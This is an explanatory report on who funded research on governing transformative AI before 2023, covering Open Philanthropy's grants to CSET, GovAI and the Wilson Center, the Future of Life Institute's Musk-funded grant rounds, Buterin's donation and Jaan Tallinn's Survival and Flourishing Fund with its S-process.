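# Who funded research on governing transformative AI before 2023, and why so few did

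## The field and its money before 2023

Research on governing transformative AI is about how governments, companies and international bodies should handle artificial intelligence powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The subject hardly existed in 2014. That year, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, did nearly all the work on the dangers of very advanced AI and spent $1.75 million between them. By 2022 the subject had a large Washington think tank and a specialist research centre, and Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, had paid for most of it.

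These sums look small compared with recent funding. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave roughly $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1 billion in 2026. The next largest source in 2025, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million.

### What the words cover

Open Philanthropy introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That is far more change than most talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" implies, but it does not require a machine that is smarter than people. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the funder's work on AI governance, wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that, in an extreme case, a few narrow systems would qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and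 this accidentally led to a large nuclear war. He thought this scenario unlikely. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, according to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*.

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how AI affects society, and the study of them. Muehlhauser's definition covers practice as well as research, so a grant to train congressional staff counts alongside a grant to write a paper. Between about 2014 and 2018, people in the field more often spoke of AI strategy, meaning research on the long-run course of AI and what to do about it. AI governance grew out of that work, and the earliest budget figures use the older label.

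Funders often put research on governing transformative AI in the same budget line as two related fields, technical AI safety and work on near-term harms. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems themselves behave as intended. A technical researcher tries to train a model that doesn't deceive its operators, while a governance researcher asks who should check the result and what should happen to a company that skips the check. Work on near-term harms deals with systems already in use, such as a lending algorithm that discriminates or cameras that track people by their faces. This work is also governance and often uses the same tools (audits, standards, liability), but research on governing transformative AI is concerned with catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction.

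Effective altruism explains much of why people paid for research on a technology that nobody had built. The movement uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, and its followers work on causes as different as global health, farm animal welfare and AI. Many of those who chose AI also hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On this view, if a great many people could live in the centuries ahead, even a small cut in the chance of extinction is worth a lot, and may be worth more than a sure benefit to people alive today.

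Open Philanthropy came out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures. It began to fund work on AI in 2015, when, according to Berger and Oehlsen, few other philanthropists were interested. Muehlhauser placed the AI programme in the longtermist part of its portfolio.

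### Farquhar's count, 2014 to 2017

In February 2017, Sebastian Farquhar added up the field's spending in a guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. He listed every organisation he could find that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. If an organisation also did other work, he estimated the relevant share of its budget from its mix of projects. He tried to count money in the year when people did the work, rather than the year it was granted. He had no budgets for companies, so he asked around about how much time their researchers spent on safety and multiplied that by a very rough $300,000 per person.

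He acknowledged leaving out a good deal. He did not include computer scientists who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons unrelated to transformative AI, or anyone who worked on near-term AI policy.

| Year | All AI safety | AI strategy | Strategy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | $0.80m | 46% |
| 2015 | $3.28m | $0.93m | 28% |
| 2016 | $6.56m | $1.50m | 23% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | $2.14m | 20% |

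The first column of money comes from Farquhar. The strategy column is the sum of the budget lines he filed under that heading. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, but those lines add up to growth of 61 per cent. The other years don't match his figure either (16 per cent in 2015, 43 per cent in the forecast for 2017). He may have had a narrower group in mind, or changed some entries after writing the text. By either figure, strategy grew more slowly than the whole field, which doubled in 2016.

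Salaries explain part of the fall in strategy's share. Several researchers moved from non-profits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Farquhar warned in work published by AI Impacts that such a move could multiply a person's cost in his model about tenfold without multiplying their output. But strategy's share still falls without the three company teams he counted, from 46 per cent in 2014 to 36 and then 30 per cent.

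In 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) spent $0.70 million on AI strategy research, and the Strategic AI Research Centre, which FHI ran jointly with Cambridge, spent another $0.50 million. Together they accounted for 80 per cent of the total. Eight small projects shared the remaining $0.30 million. None had more than about $70,000, and seven of them relied on a grant round that Elon Musk had paid for in 2015.

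Probably little of this money went to governance. FHI's line was for "macrostrategy", which covers broad questions about humanity's long-run prospects. Harvard's project was on mechanism design for AI architectures and Cornell's was on computational complexity. Farquhar classed only one line as international relations, a group at Yale working on the global politics of AI under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. He guessed its funding at $20,000 for 2016 and $100,000 for 2017. Some people at FHI certainly thought about policy, so the true figure for governance is higher than $20,000, but $1.5 million is a generous upper limit.

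Farquhar noticed the gap and suspected that funders found it harder to say what a pipeline of non-technical researchers should look like. He suggested that somebody set up a master's or doctoral course.

### Open Philanthropy's governance grants

Governance research first got its money much as Dafoe's Yale group did, from a funder that trusted one researcher and paid for his next few hires. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale worth $299,320, which paid for two research assistants, travel, conferences and Dafoe's move to Oxford for a year. In 2018 it recommended £323,646 (about $430,000 at the time) for the same research at FHI. Dafoe's group became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)* records a further $450,000 in 2020, which covered visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc.

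The Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, received funding on a similar scale for seminars on AI policy. Open Philanthropy first gave it $400,000 over two years in 2018. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* records a further $368,440, and Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)* records another $496,540. The last grant was $291,214 to pilot a training programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program*. Open Philanthropy hoped the seminars would inform decisions in Washington and help it find influential experts to support.

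In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is $11 million a year, slightly more than Farquhar had forecast for the entire AI safety field in 2017.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why the funder supported the center. Open Philanthropy thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and that superiority does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races and may make both more likely. It expected demands for government action on AI to grow in ways nobody could foresee in detail, so it wanted to pay for good advice in advance. It also had great faith in the founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the American intelligence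 services. But it worried that the grant might be premature, and that the center might draw attention to AI and bring on early, harmful regulation. It would also have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

He did leave, and the funding increased. Good Ventures lists another $8 million in January 2021, and Open Philanthropy added $38.92 million over three years in August 2021. Dewey Murdick was director by then. Including the earlier grant, the three total $101.9 million. CSET reported the last increase as $42 million and its total as more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. It called Open Philanthropy its "main funder". The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation was among the smaller funders.

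Open Philanthropy's ten grants to Dafoe's group, the Wilson Center and CSET total about $104.7 million, of which CSET received 97 per cent. Open Philanthropy made other governance grants too, but with so much going to CSET, a researcher elsewhere who wanted to study, say, treaties on advanced AI had far less money available than large totals for the field suggest.

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 post, Muehlhauser listed all 37 of its grants since 2015 that were made at least partly for governance reasons, and guessed what fraction of each had supported governance. He put 22 of them above 90 per cent, including 14 from 2020. Of the 18 grants from 2015 to 2018, he put seven above 90 per cent, seven under 35 per cent and four in between. The seven under 35 per cent went to FHI, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies) and the careers adviser 80,000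 Hours. So even the dominant funder made only a handful of dedicated governance grants in those four years.

Choosing such grants was hard because Muehlhauser often could not tell whether a policy goal would help or hurt. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He called this problem sign uncertainty and illustrated it with a $1 million grant that has a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40 per cent chance of achieving nothing, a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm and the same chance of benefit, its expected value falls to 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000.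 A funder that looks for rare, very large successes can accept many grants that do nothing, but grants that might do harm are harder to accept, and Muehlhauser met them more often in AI governance than in technical work on alignment.

His model of success came from large mainstream foundations, which had once done for nuclear weapons what Open Philanthropy hoped to do for AI. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Its report helped persuade Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to sponsor the law under which the United States later funded the dismantling of more than 7,600 warheads.

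### McAleese's totals by funder

Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which he last updated in January 2025, provides the most convenient comparison for the other funders. It draws mainly on the funders' own public grant databases.

| Funder | AI safety grants, as McAleese counts them | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $336m | from 2017 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $53m | from 2019 |
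| FTX Future Fund | about $32m | February to August 2022 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $10m | from 2017 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian software entrepreneur. The FTX Future Fund gave away cryptocurrency wealth until its backer went bankrupt in November 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations to make small grants. By these figures, Open Philanthropy gave about three and a half times as much as the other three funds combined.

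The table's figures cover different periods, some of which run past 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $53 million includes $30 million from 2023 alone, and an earlier edition of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put the fund's 2022 total at about $7 million. The gap before 2023 was therefore wider than the table suggests, except during the brief period of FTX funding.

McAleese also estimated what four companies (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture) spent on their own safety teams. He multiplied rough headcounts by salaries, then doubled the result to cover other costs, which gave about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). Because that money went to the companies' own research staff, little of it can have reached outside researchers who studied governance.

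These figures cover AI safety as a whole, including a large share for technical research, so they don't measure governance funding alone. CSET accounts for about 30 per cent of Open Philanthropy's $336 million, which sets a rough minimum for its governance share. This assumes the total includes the CSET grants, as it should, since Open Philanthropy files them under its general AI programme. The other three funders published no estimates like Muehlhauser's, so the only way to find their governance shares is to go through their grants and judge each recipient.

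McAleese's and Farquhar's counts share a deeper limit, because both began with people and funds who already described themselves as working on the risks of advanced AI. McAleese says that he looked at funds linked to effective altruism and at the leading AI companies, and that he did not try to measure money for fairness, privacy, disinformation or jobs. Neither count would include a traditional foundation that paid for a workshop on AI and nuclear stability, so they cannot show that mainstream funders stayed away. Open Philanthropy's position as the largest funder is more certain. To overtake it in governance, another foundation would have had to spend sums comparable to the CSET grants, and a second think tank of that size would be hard to overlook.

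### Where the totals go wrong

CSET also shows how much the funding total depends on the definition of governance. Muehlhauser put the founding grant in his top band, but his stated policy was to fund work that might improve the outcome of transformative AI even if the grantee had no interest in the subject. CSET set out to advise policymakers on AI and security in general, with particular attention to what other countries were doing. More than $100 million went to the governance of transformative AI if one classifies grants by the funder's motive, but much less if one classifies them by the subject of the reports. Either rule is defensible, but it would be unfair to judge Open Philanthropy by its motives and everyone else by their topics, because a foundation that paid for work on algorithmic audits may also have helped with transformative AI without meaning to.

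Mixed grants make this worse, because a grant in Muehlhauser's middle band put somewhere between 35 and 90 per cent of its money towards governance. $10 million in such grants might therefore include anywhere from $3.5 million to $9 million for governance. He called the percentages guesses and said they played no official part in the budget.

Annual funding totals depend on whether grants are counted when they are announced or when they are spent. CSET received $55 million in 2019 and nothing in 2020 if grants are counted by announcement, but perhaps $11 million in each year if they are counted by spending. A chart of announcements shows Open Philanthropy's funding rising and falling sharply from year to year, even though its grantees worked at a steady pace. Farquhar adjusted for this by assuming that researchers who won grants in 2015 spent nothing that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per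 cent in 2017 and the rest later. The difference between announcement and payment also matters for the FTX Future Fund. Many recipients of its later grants had to return the money in the bankruptcy, so McAleese excluded everything after the start of August 2022.

The hardest errors to spot come from regranting, where a funder gives to an intermediary that either picks the final recipients or just passes the money on. Musk and Open Philanthropy both paid for the Strategic AI Research Centre, but their money went through the Future of Life Institute to a centre that FHI helped to run. A careless reader could count four sources of support. Farquhar counted it once, under FHI, and admitted that he might have made mistakes elsewhere because there was so much regranting. GovAI's $450,000 in 2020 also came through an intermediary, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles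 money for university researchers. A handful of new funds appeared in 2023 with up to $9.7 million between them, but *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* cautioned that it was "unclear how much is additional money".

In 2022 about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy. An applicant whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could apply to the fund and be judged by a different committee, but much of the money still came from Open Philanthropy. To avoid counting that money twice, McAleese subtracted it from Open Philanthropy's column in his yearly chart. The chart's total is therefore correct, but it understates how much Open Philanthropy gave.

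## The Future of Life Institute's grants

Elon Musk offered money for research on AI risk slightly before Open Philanthropy did. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that was less than a year old and relied almost entirely on volunteers. Open Philanthropy named risks from AI as a priority two months later.

The pledge followed a conference the institute held in Puerto Rico at the start of that month. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, paid for the event, and 79 people came for three days of talks, according to the institute's 2015 annual report, *Making a Difference*. The conference led to a document on research priorities and an open letter that called for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter, as did the founders of DeepMind. Musk, who had attended, said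 he was committing the money because he agreed with leading researchers that AI safety was important, as Kumar reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015).

Governance was due to get the smaller share from the start. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had helped to organise the conference, announced that a majority of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields including economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

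### How the 2015 competition worked

The institute published its call for proposals the same month and offered about $6 million of Musk's money in the first round. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would support small teams for up to three years. Centre grants of roughly $500,000 to $2 million would set up new research centres, which had to work on AI policy.

The call, on the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page, included questions for such a centre about whether rules should apply to the whole world, one country or a single organisation, whether they should be mandatory, and whether anyone could verify that developers were obeying them. The institute expected most of a centre's work to go into comparing policies, with detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each one. The institute was requesting research on governing transformative AI a year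 before Open Philanthropy introduced that term.

The institute also wanted to avoid funding research that others would pay for. It warned applicants that projects suited to its grants would generally be a poor fit for the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the American military's research agency, because the institute wanted work too speculative or long-term for them. It gave priority to projects that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was in 2015.

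Applicants sent a short summary, a draft budget and a CV by 1 March. Reviewers screened these and invited the best applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, by 17 May. Outside experts assessed the full proposals, and a panel met in late June to rank them by expected benefit per dollar. The institute announced the winners on 1 July.

Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, an average of about $350,000. The institute chose 37 of them, roughly one in eight, and recommended grants worth about 6 per cent of the money requested.

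The grants went out through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The holder of such an account recommends grants and the charity hosting it legally makes them, so the foundation's name could appear on a grant that Musk had paid for and the institute had chosen. InfluenceWatch, a website about the funding of advocacy groups, lists both the Musk Foundation and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among the institute's own funders, though some of that may well be the same money.

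### $7 million or $6.5 million

The institute has published several totals for the round. The total was about $7 million in its July 2015 announcement and $7.1 million in its annual report, and is now $6.5 million on its programme page. The annual report also lists all 37 grants, which add up to $6,704,830.

The $7.1 million figure is probably the amount available to spend. Musk's $6 million and the $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy added make $7,186,000, about $480,000 more than the total of the listed grants. The $6.5 million is harder to explain. The list shows recommended amounts, so some recipients may have received less. Leaving out two grants for rationality training also gives almost exactly $6.5 million, but the programme page still counts 37 researchers, so that match may be a coincidence. Readers can check only the itemised total, so $6.70 million is the best base for calculating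 governance's share.

### The policy and strategy grants

Ten of the 37 grants went to work on policy, strategy or the social effects of AI.

| Investigator | Question or purpose | Amount | Mainly about catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | What technical and policy responses does smarter-than-human AI require? | $1,500,000 | Yes |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | How can experts in different fields keep autonomous machines safe and controllable? | $180,000 | No |
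| Heather Roff, Denver | How can people keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons? | $136,918 | No |
| Michael Wooldridge, Oxford | What should a code of ethics for AI research contain? | $125,000 | No |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism | Which safety work should come first when nobody knows how soon advanced AI will arrive? | $119,670 | Yes |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | Who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm? | $116,974 | No |
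| Seth Baum, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | How might people build superintelligence, and what would make it safer? | $100,000 | Yes |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | How can society manage the move to an AI economy? | $76,318 | No |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | A one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work | $69,000 | No |
| Katja Grace, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | When will human-level AI arrive, and what will follow? | $49,310 | Yes |

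Bostrom's centre accounts for so much of the money that excluding it changes the shares greatly. The last column here leaves the centre out of both the round's total and the governance figure.

| | With Bostrom's centre | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All policy and strategy grants | $2.47m (37%) | $0.97m (19%) |
| Those mainly about catastrophic risk | $1.77m (26%) | $0.27m (5%) |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Michael Wellman's $200,000 project at Michigan, on the threat that AI poses to the financial system, would raise the policy share to 40 per cent if it were counted as policy. Roff's project was about human control over the use of force, though autonomous weapons might one day cause a catastrophe. The table also leaves out the Harvard and Cornell grants that Farquhar filed under strategy.

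Bostrom's project, the Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, was a joint venture between FHI and CSER. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) described the centre's subject as "policy and technical research", and the centre planned to bring policy analysts together with computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers. Less than the full $1.5 million grant therefore went to governance. Spread over three years, the grant comes to $500,000 a year, which matches Farquhar's figure for 2016. The winners had close ties to the donor, Musk, who was an adviser to CSER. However, Open Philanthropy attended the panel's final meeting and thought that the panel chose proposals on quality and did not unduly favour people already in the field.

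The other three grants on catastrophic risk were for strategy more than governance. Baum planned to draw fault trees, diagrams that break an outcome down into the events that would have to happen first. He would estimate the chance of each step towards superintelligence and then see how much an action such as a government safety requirement changed the result. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* also summarised Cotton-Barratt's plan to model the trade-off between working on long-term and near-term problems. Researchers can leave long-term problems for later, when more people may be working on them, but if they put off near-term ones they lose the chance to help. He would use the model to compare the two under different guesses about when advanced AI will arrive, and recommend what to fund and what to ask of policymakers.

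Such grants paid for very little labour. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the $49,310 for AI Impacts, together with $8,700 from FHI, was enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016 and a few extras.

In the call, the institute had estimated that half the money would go to computer science, 20 per cent to policy, 15 per cent to law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent to education. If the four grants on catastrophic risk count as policy, policy got 26 per cent, more than estimated. Computer science got about 60 per cent, law, ethics and economics 7 per cent, and conferences and education another 7 per cent. The institute had said that the number and quality of applications would decide the split, so perhaps few lawyers and economists applied, or the reviewers liked their proposals less. It kept the rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders can't tell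 which.

### Open Philanthropy's part in the round

Before Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the competition's first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. In about May, Open Philanthropy told the institute that it planned to add at least $1 million, and it settled on $1,186,000 at the panel's meeting in June.

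Musk's terms were a second reason for the grant. He had capped his contribution at $6 million and required the institute to pay it out at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel chose a one-year project costing $100,000, it would use that much of the first year's allowance but leave the same amount unspent in each of the next two years. The institute could spend the whole $6 million only if nearly every project lasted three years. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, and Lempel also reworked the budgets of about ten projects to spread them over a longer period.

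Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the money but had more influence over the choice of winners. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 first-round proposals, of which ten advanced and four eventually won grants. In a review about a year and a half later, Open Philanthropy wrote that those four would probably have failed without him. It also estimated that eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off before it offered its money, though the panel might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants. Daniel Dewey helped the institute run the competition and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk.

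Open Philanthropy had heard complaints from applicants through its advisers, mostly about the terms. Universities take a share of research grants to cover buildings and administration, and the institute had limited this overhead to 15 per cent. Some applicants didn't know whether they were supposed to negotiate the limit with their universities. Others worried about who sat on the review panel, or about the decision to fund more projects by making the average grant smaller.

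During the second stage, the institute advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, the rough minimum in the call. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who were thinking of withdrawing because the money no longer seemed worth the work of applying. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the stages. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners included so little deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems.

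In its later review, Open Philanthropy was surprised at how little many projects cost. They averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected to pay for one graduate student. A philosopher or lawyer could write a paper on such a grant, or perhaps a book, but only the centre grant was large enough to hire a team.

Open Philanthropy counted six policy and strategy projects among the grants, without naming them, and thought it probably would not have wanted to fund them directly. It had looked at them only briefly and had little confidence in this judgement. It also thought that at least some of them might have gone ahead without the competition. Open Philanthropy's judgement about funding them is still the best evidence that Musk's money made a difference to governance research, because the money supported people whom the field's main funder would probably have turned down. Bostrom's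 centre, FHI, may be an exception, since Open Philanthropy later funded it.

The same review raised a problem that affects any count of the field's funding. Open Philanthropy had grown more worried that researchers would present their existing work as relevant to AI safety and then carry on as before, so a grant to an outsider might pay for ordinary computer science. Eight grants had also gone to people or organisations within effective altruism who might well have pursued similar projects anyway. The institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the round, but that figure doesn't show how many would have been written without the grants.

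### The 2018 round

The institute had planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas looked most promising. It did not announce a second round until July 2018, three years after the first. First-round winners could still collect yearly instalments during the gap, but anyone who took up the subject in 2016 or 2017 had no new round to apply to.

The second round gave $2.0 million to ten projects, and the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) again thanked Musk for the money. This round had a narrower subject, which co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna described as safety and strategy for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

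*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists two clear governance grants. Allan Dafoe received $276,000 for the Governance of AI Programme, which later became GovAI. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to model when rival developers would keep to a safety agreement during a race to build advanced AI. Han hoped the model would help governments judge when to regulate. Both grants concerned transformative AI, and together they made up 25 per cent of the round. Counting a $220,000 Cambridge project on types of general AI and their risks would raise the share to 36 per cent, but that project sounds closer to technical work.

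Dafoe's grant shows how few researchers the funders had to choose from. Open Philanthropy had already recommended about $730,000 for his work, so the institute's $276,000 brought the total to just over $1 million, about 27 per cent of it from Musk. The grant gave Dafoe's group a second backer but did not bring a new group into the field. Han's grant did more to widen the field, because Teesside was not one of the usual places for this research.

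Over the two rounds, governance and strategy received about $3.0 million on the broad definition, or $2.3 million if only work on catastrophic risk counts. Some of that money came from Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy paid its full $1,186,000 towards the first round, Musk paid about $5.5 million for that round and $2.0 million for the second, which leaves about $2.5 million of his pledge that does not appear in either list of grants. That money may have gone to reviews and administration, or to other projects, or Musk may never have handed it over.

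Open Philanthropy helped fund the institute's own operations. It lists general support of $100,000 in 2017, $250,000 in 2018, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020.

### Vitalik Buterin's gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave the institute a large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose anonymous creator had sent him half of all the coins. The gift is usually valued at $665.8 million, far more than Musk had promised the institute.

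That was its value on paper. Anyone selling a large block of such a coin soon runs out of buyers at the current price and has to accept less for the rest. News of a big gift can also lower the price, because other holders expect the charity to sell. When Buterin donated Shiba Inu coins to an Indian Covid relief fund in May 2021, their price fell by 33 per cent (Fortune, 2021).

The institute has not published what it got for the coins, but its accounts give an upper limit. Intellispect, a website that compiles tax filings, lists the institute's 2021 revenue as $549.5 million and its expenses as $16.1 million. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, it began 2022 with net assets of $537.1 million. Adding back the 2021 expenses gives about $553 million, which includes everything else it owned. The coins therefore cannot have been worth much more than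 $550 million to the institute, at least $110 million less than the usual figure. They may have brought in even less if it still held some at the end of 2021 and later sold them at a loss.

By the end of 2022, only $11.6 million was left. The institute had lost $150.8 million on its investments and recorded $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations. Taken at face value, those grants exceed all the AI safety funding that McAleese attributed to Open Philanthropy from 2017 onwards.

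Nearly all of the $372.7 million probably went into an endowment, a fund that a charity invests to pay for its future work. The accounts don't name the recipients, but later records suggest this. InfluenceWatch reports that the institute turned most of Buterin's gift into an endowment and had an income of $624,714 in 2023. The institute's accounts for that year show donations of $4,874,714, exactly $4.25 million more, and the difference looks like a payment from a separate body. For 2024, the German parliament's lobbying register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), shows a gift of about €20.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, nearly all the institute's income. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, however, attributes only $85,000 of that year's income to individual and new donors and says that the endowment covered the rest of the institute's spending.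 The simplest explanation is that the Lightcone Foundation holds the endowment.

The amount that reached governance research before 2023 was much smaller. In July 2021 the institute announced a $25 million grant programme with Buterin's money, but the announcement doesn't show how much it had paid out by the end of 2022. Intellispect counts 12 grants worth $13.9 million from 2019 to 2021, on all subjects and including some from before Buterin's gift. The institute made grants of $9.9 million in 2023. If it gave outside groups about as much in 2022, the total for 2019 to 2022 would be around $24 million. Governance projects received between 25 and 37 per cent of Musk's two rounds, and the same shares of $24 million would be $6 million to $9 million. That range is a guess at the upper limit, and the true figure could be close to zero, because the accounts don't identify any governance projects.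 The institute also spent $5.1 million on its own programmes in 2022, which presumably included policy advocacy.

Buterin attached no conditions to the gift and has no role in the institute's decisions, so this money, unlike the funding for the 2015 competition, was independent of Open Philanthropy. At the start of 2022 the institute had about five times as much money as Open Philanthropy had given to Dafoe's group, the Wilson Center and CSET combined. It then lost more on investments in one year than Open Philanthropy had given CSET since 2019.

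## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico conference that led to Musk's pledge, and kept giving long after Musk's two rounds ended. He is an Estonian programmer who helped write Kazaa, a file-sharing program, and then Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for about $2.6 billion. He invested in technology startups, including DeepMind before Google bought it, and later held a lot of cryptocurrency. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger from AI than any other technology investor, though he was much less famous than Musk.

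Tallinn took up the subject around 2009, after reading essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. In 2012 he founded CSER at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and in 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute with four others. The institute ran the 2015 competition and CSER shared the competition's largest grant, so Tallinn had shaped the field before he had his own fund.

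### From direct gifts to a fund

At first Tallinn gave directly to organisations he chose himself. From 2017 he also gave through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, had helped to found. BERI mostly hires staff and buys equipment for university research groups, because their universities' rules can slow their spending. Tallinn's donations also let it run a grant programme for other organisations.

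In 2019 that programme gave about $2 million to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Critch set up with Tallinn's support. A donor's money could pass through several organisations before it reached a researcher. For example, a $70,000 grant to AI Impacts later that year went from Tallinn through BERI and the new fund to MIRI, which received it on behalf of AI Impacts.

The fund describes itself as a "virtual fund" because it mainly organises applications and assessments to help donors decide where to give. It spent about $2.2 million of its own money in its first three rounds and nothing after that. Tallinn and a few other donors paid for the rest directly, so grants attributed to the fund usually came from Tallinn.

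*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020) committed him to give, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) reports that the lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, which set the minimum at $14.4 million, and that he made $22 million of grants. The formula let his giving grow with his wealth, but it made planning hard for research groups, since nobody knows a year's lowest price until the year is over.

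### How the S-process works

The fund chooses grants through its S-process, short for "simulation process". For each round, it recruits about six "recommenders" to assess the applications. The fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) describes most of the steps, and its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) adds the algorithm.

1. Each recommender writes a "marginal value function" for every application. This is a schedule of how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The first $100,000 might hire a researcher, while the fifth might only pay for a nicer office.
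2. An algorithm turns these schedules into a list of grants.
3. The recommenders discuss the result, change their schedules and run the simulation again.
4. The funder writes similar schedules for the recommenders, which express how much it is worth to leave the next dollar to each person's judgement.
5. The funder makes any final adjustments, and the fund publishes the amounts.

In an invented example, a funder has $400,000 to divide between an institute that studies AI treaties, a technical safety lab and a law conference. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, give points to each additional $100,000 that each of the three could receive.

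| Applicant | Ana's points for the first, second and third $100,000 | Ben's points for the same |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty institute | 10, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Safety lab | 5, 4, 1 | 9, 7, 5 |
| Law conference | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 1, 0 |

Suppose the funder trusts Ana and Ben equally, so each controls $200,000, and they take turns allocating $100,000 at a time. (The real software may order the steps differently.) Ana gives the treaty institute its first $100,000, which she values at 10 points, and Ben gives the lab its first, which he values at 9. Ana then chooses the institute again because she values a second $100,000 for it at 6 points and a second $100,000 for the lab at only 4. Ben gives the lab its second $100,000, which he values at 7 points. The institute and the lab end up with $200,000 each, and the conference gets nothing.

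A committee that averaged the scores would instead fund the lab's first $100,000 (7 points), the lab's second (5.5), the institute's first (5) and the conference's first (3.5). The institute would lose half its grant to the conference, which neither recommender ranked first.

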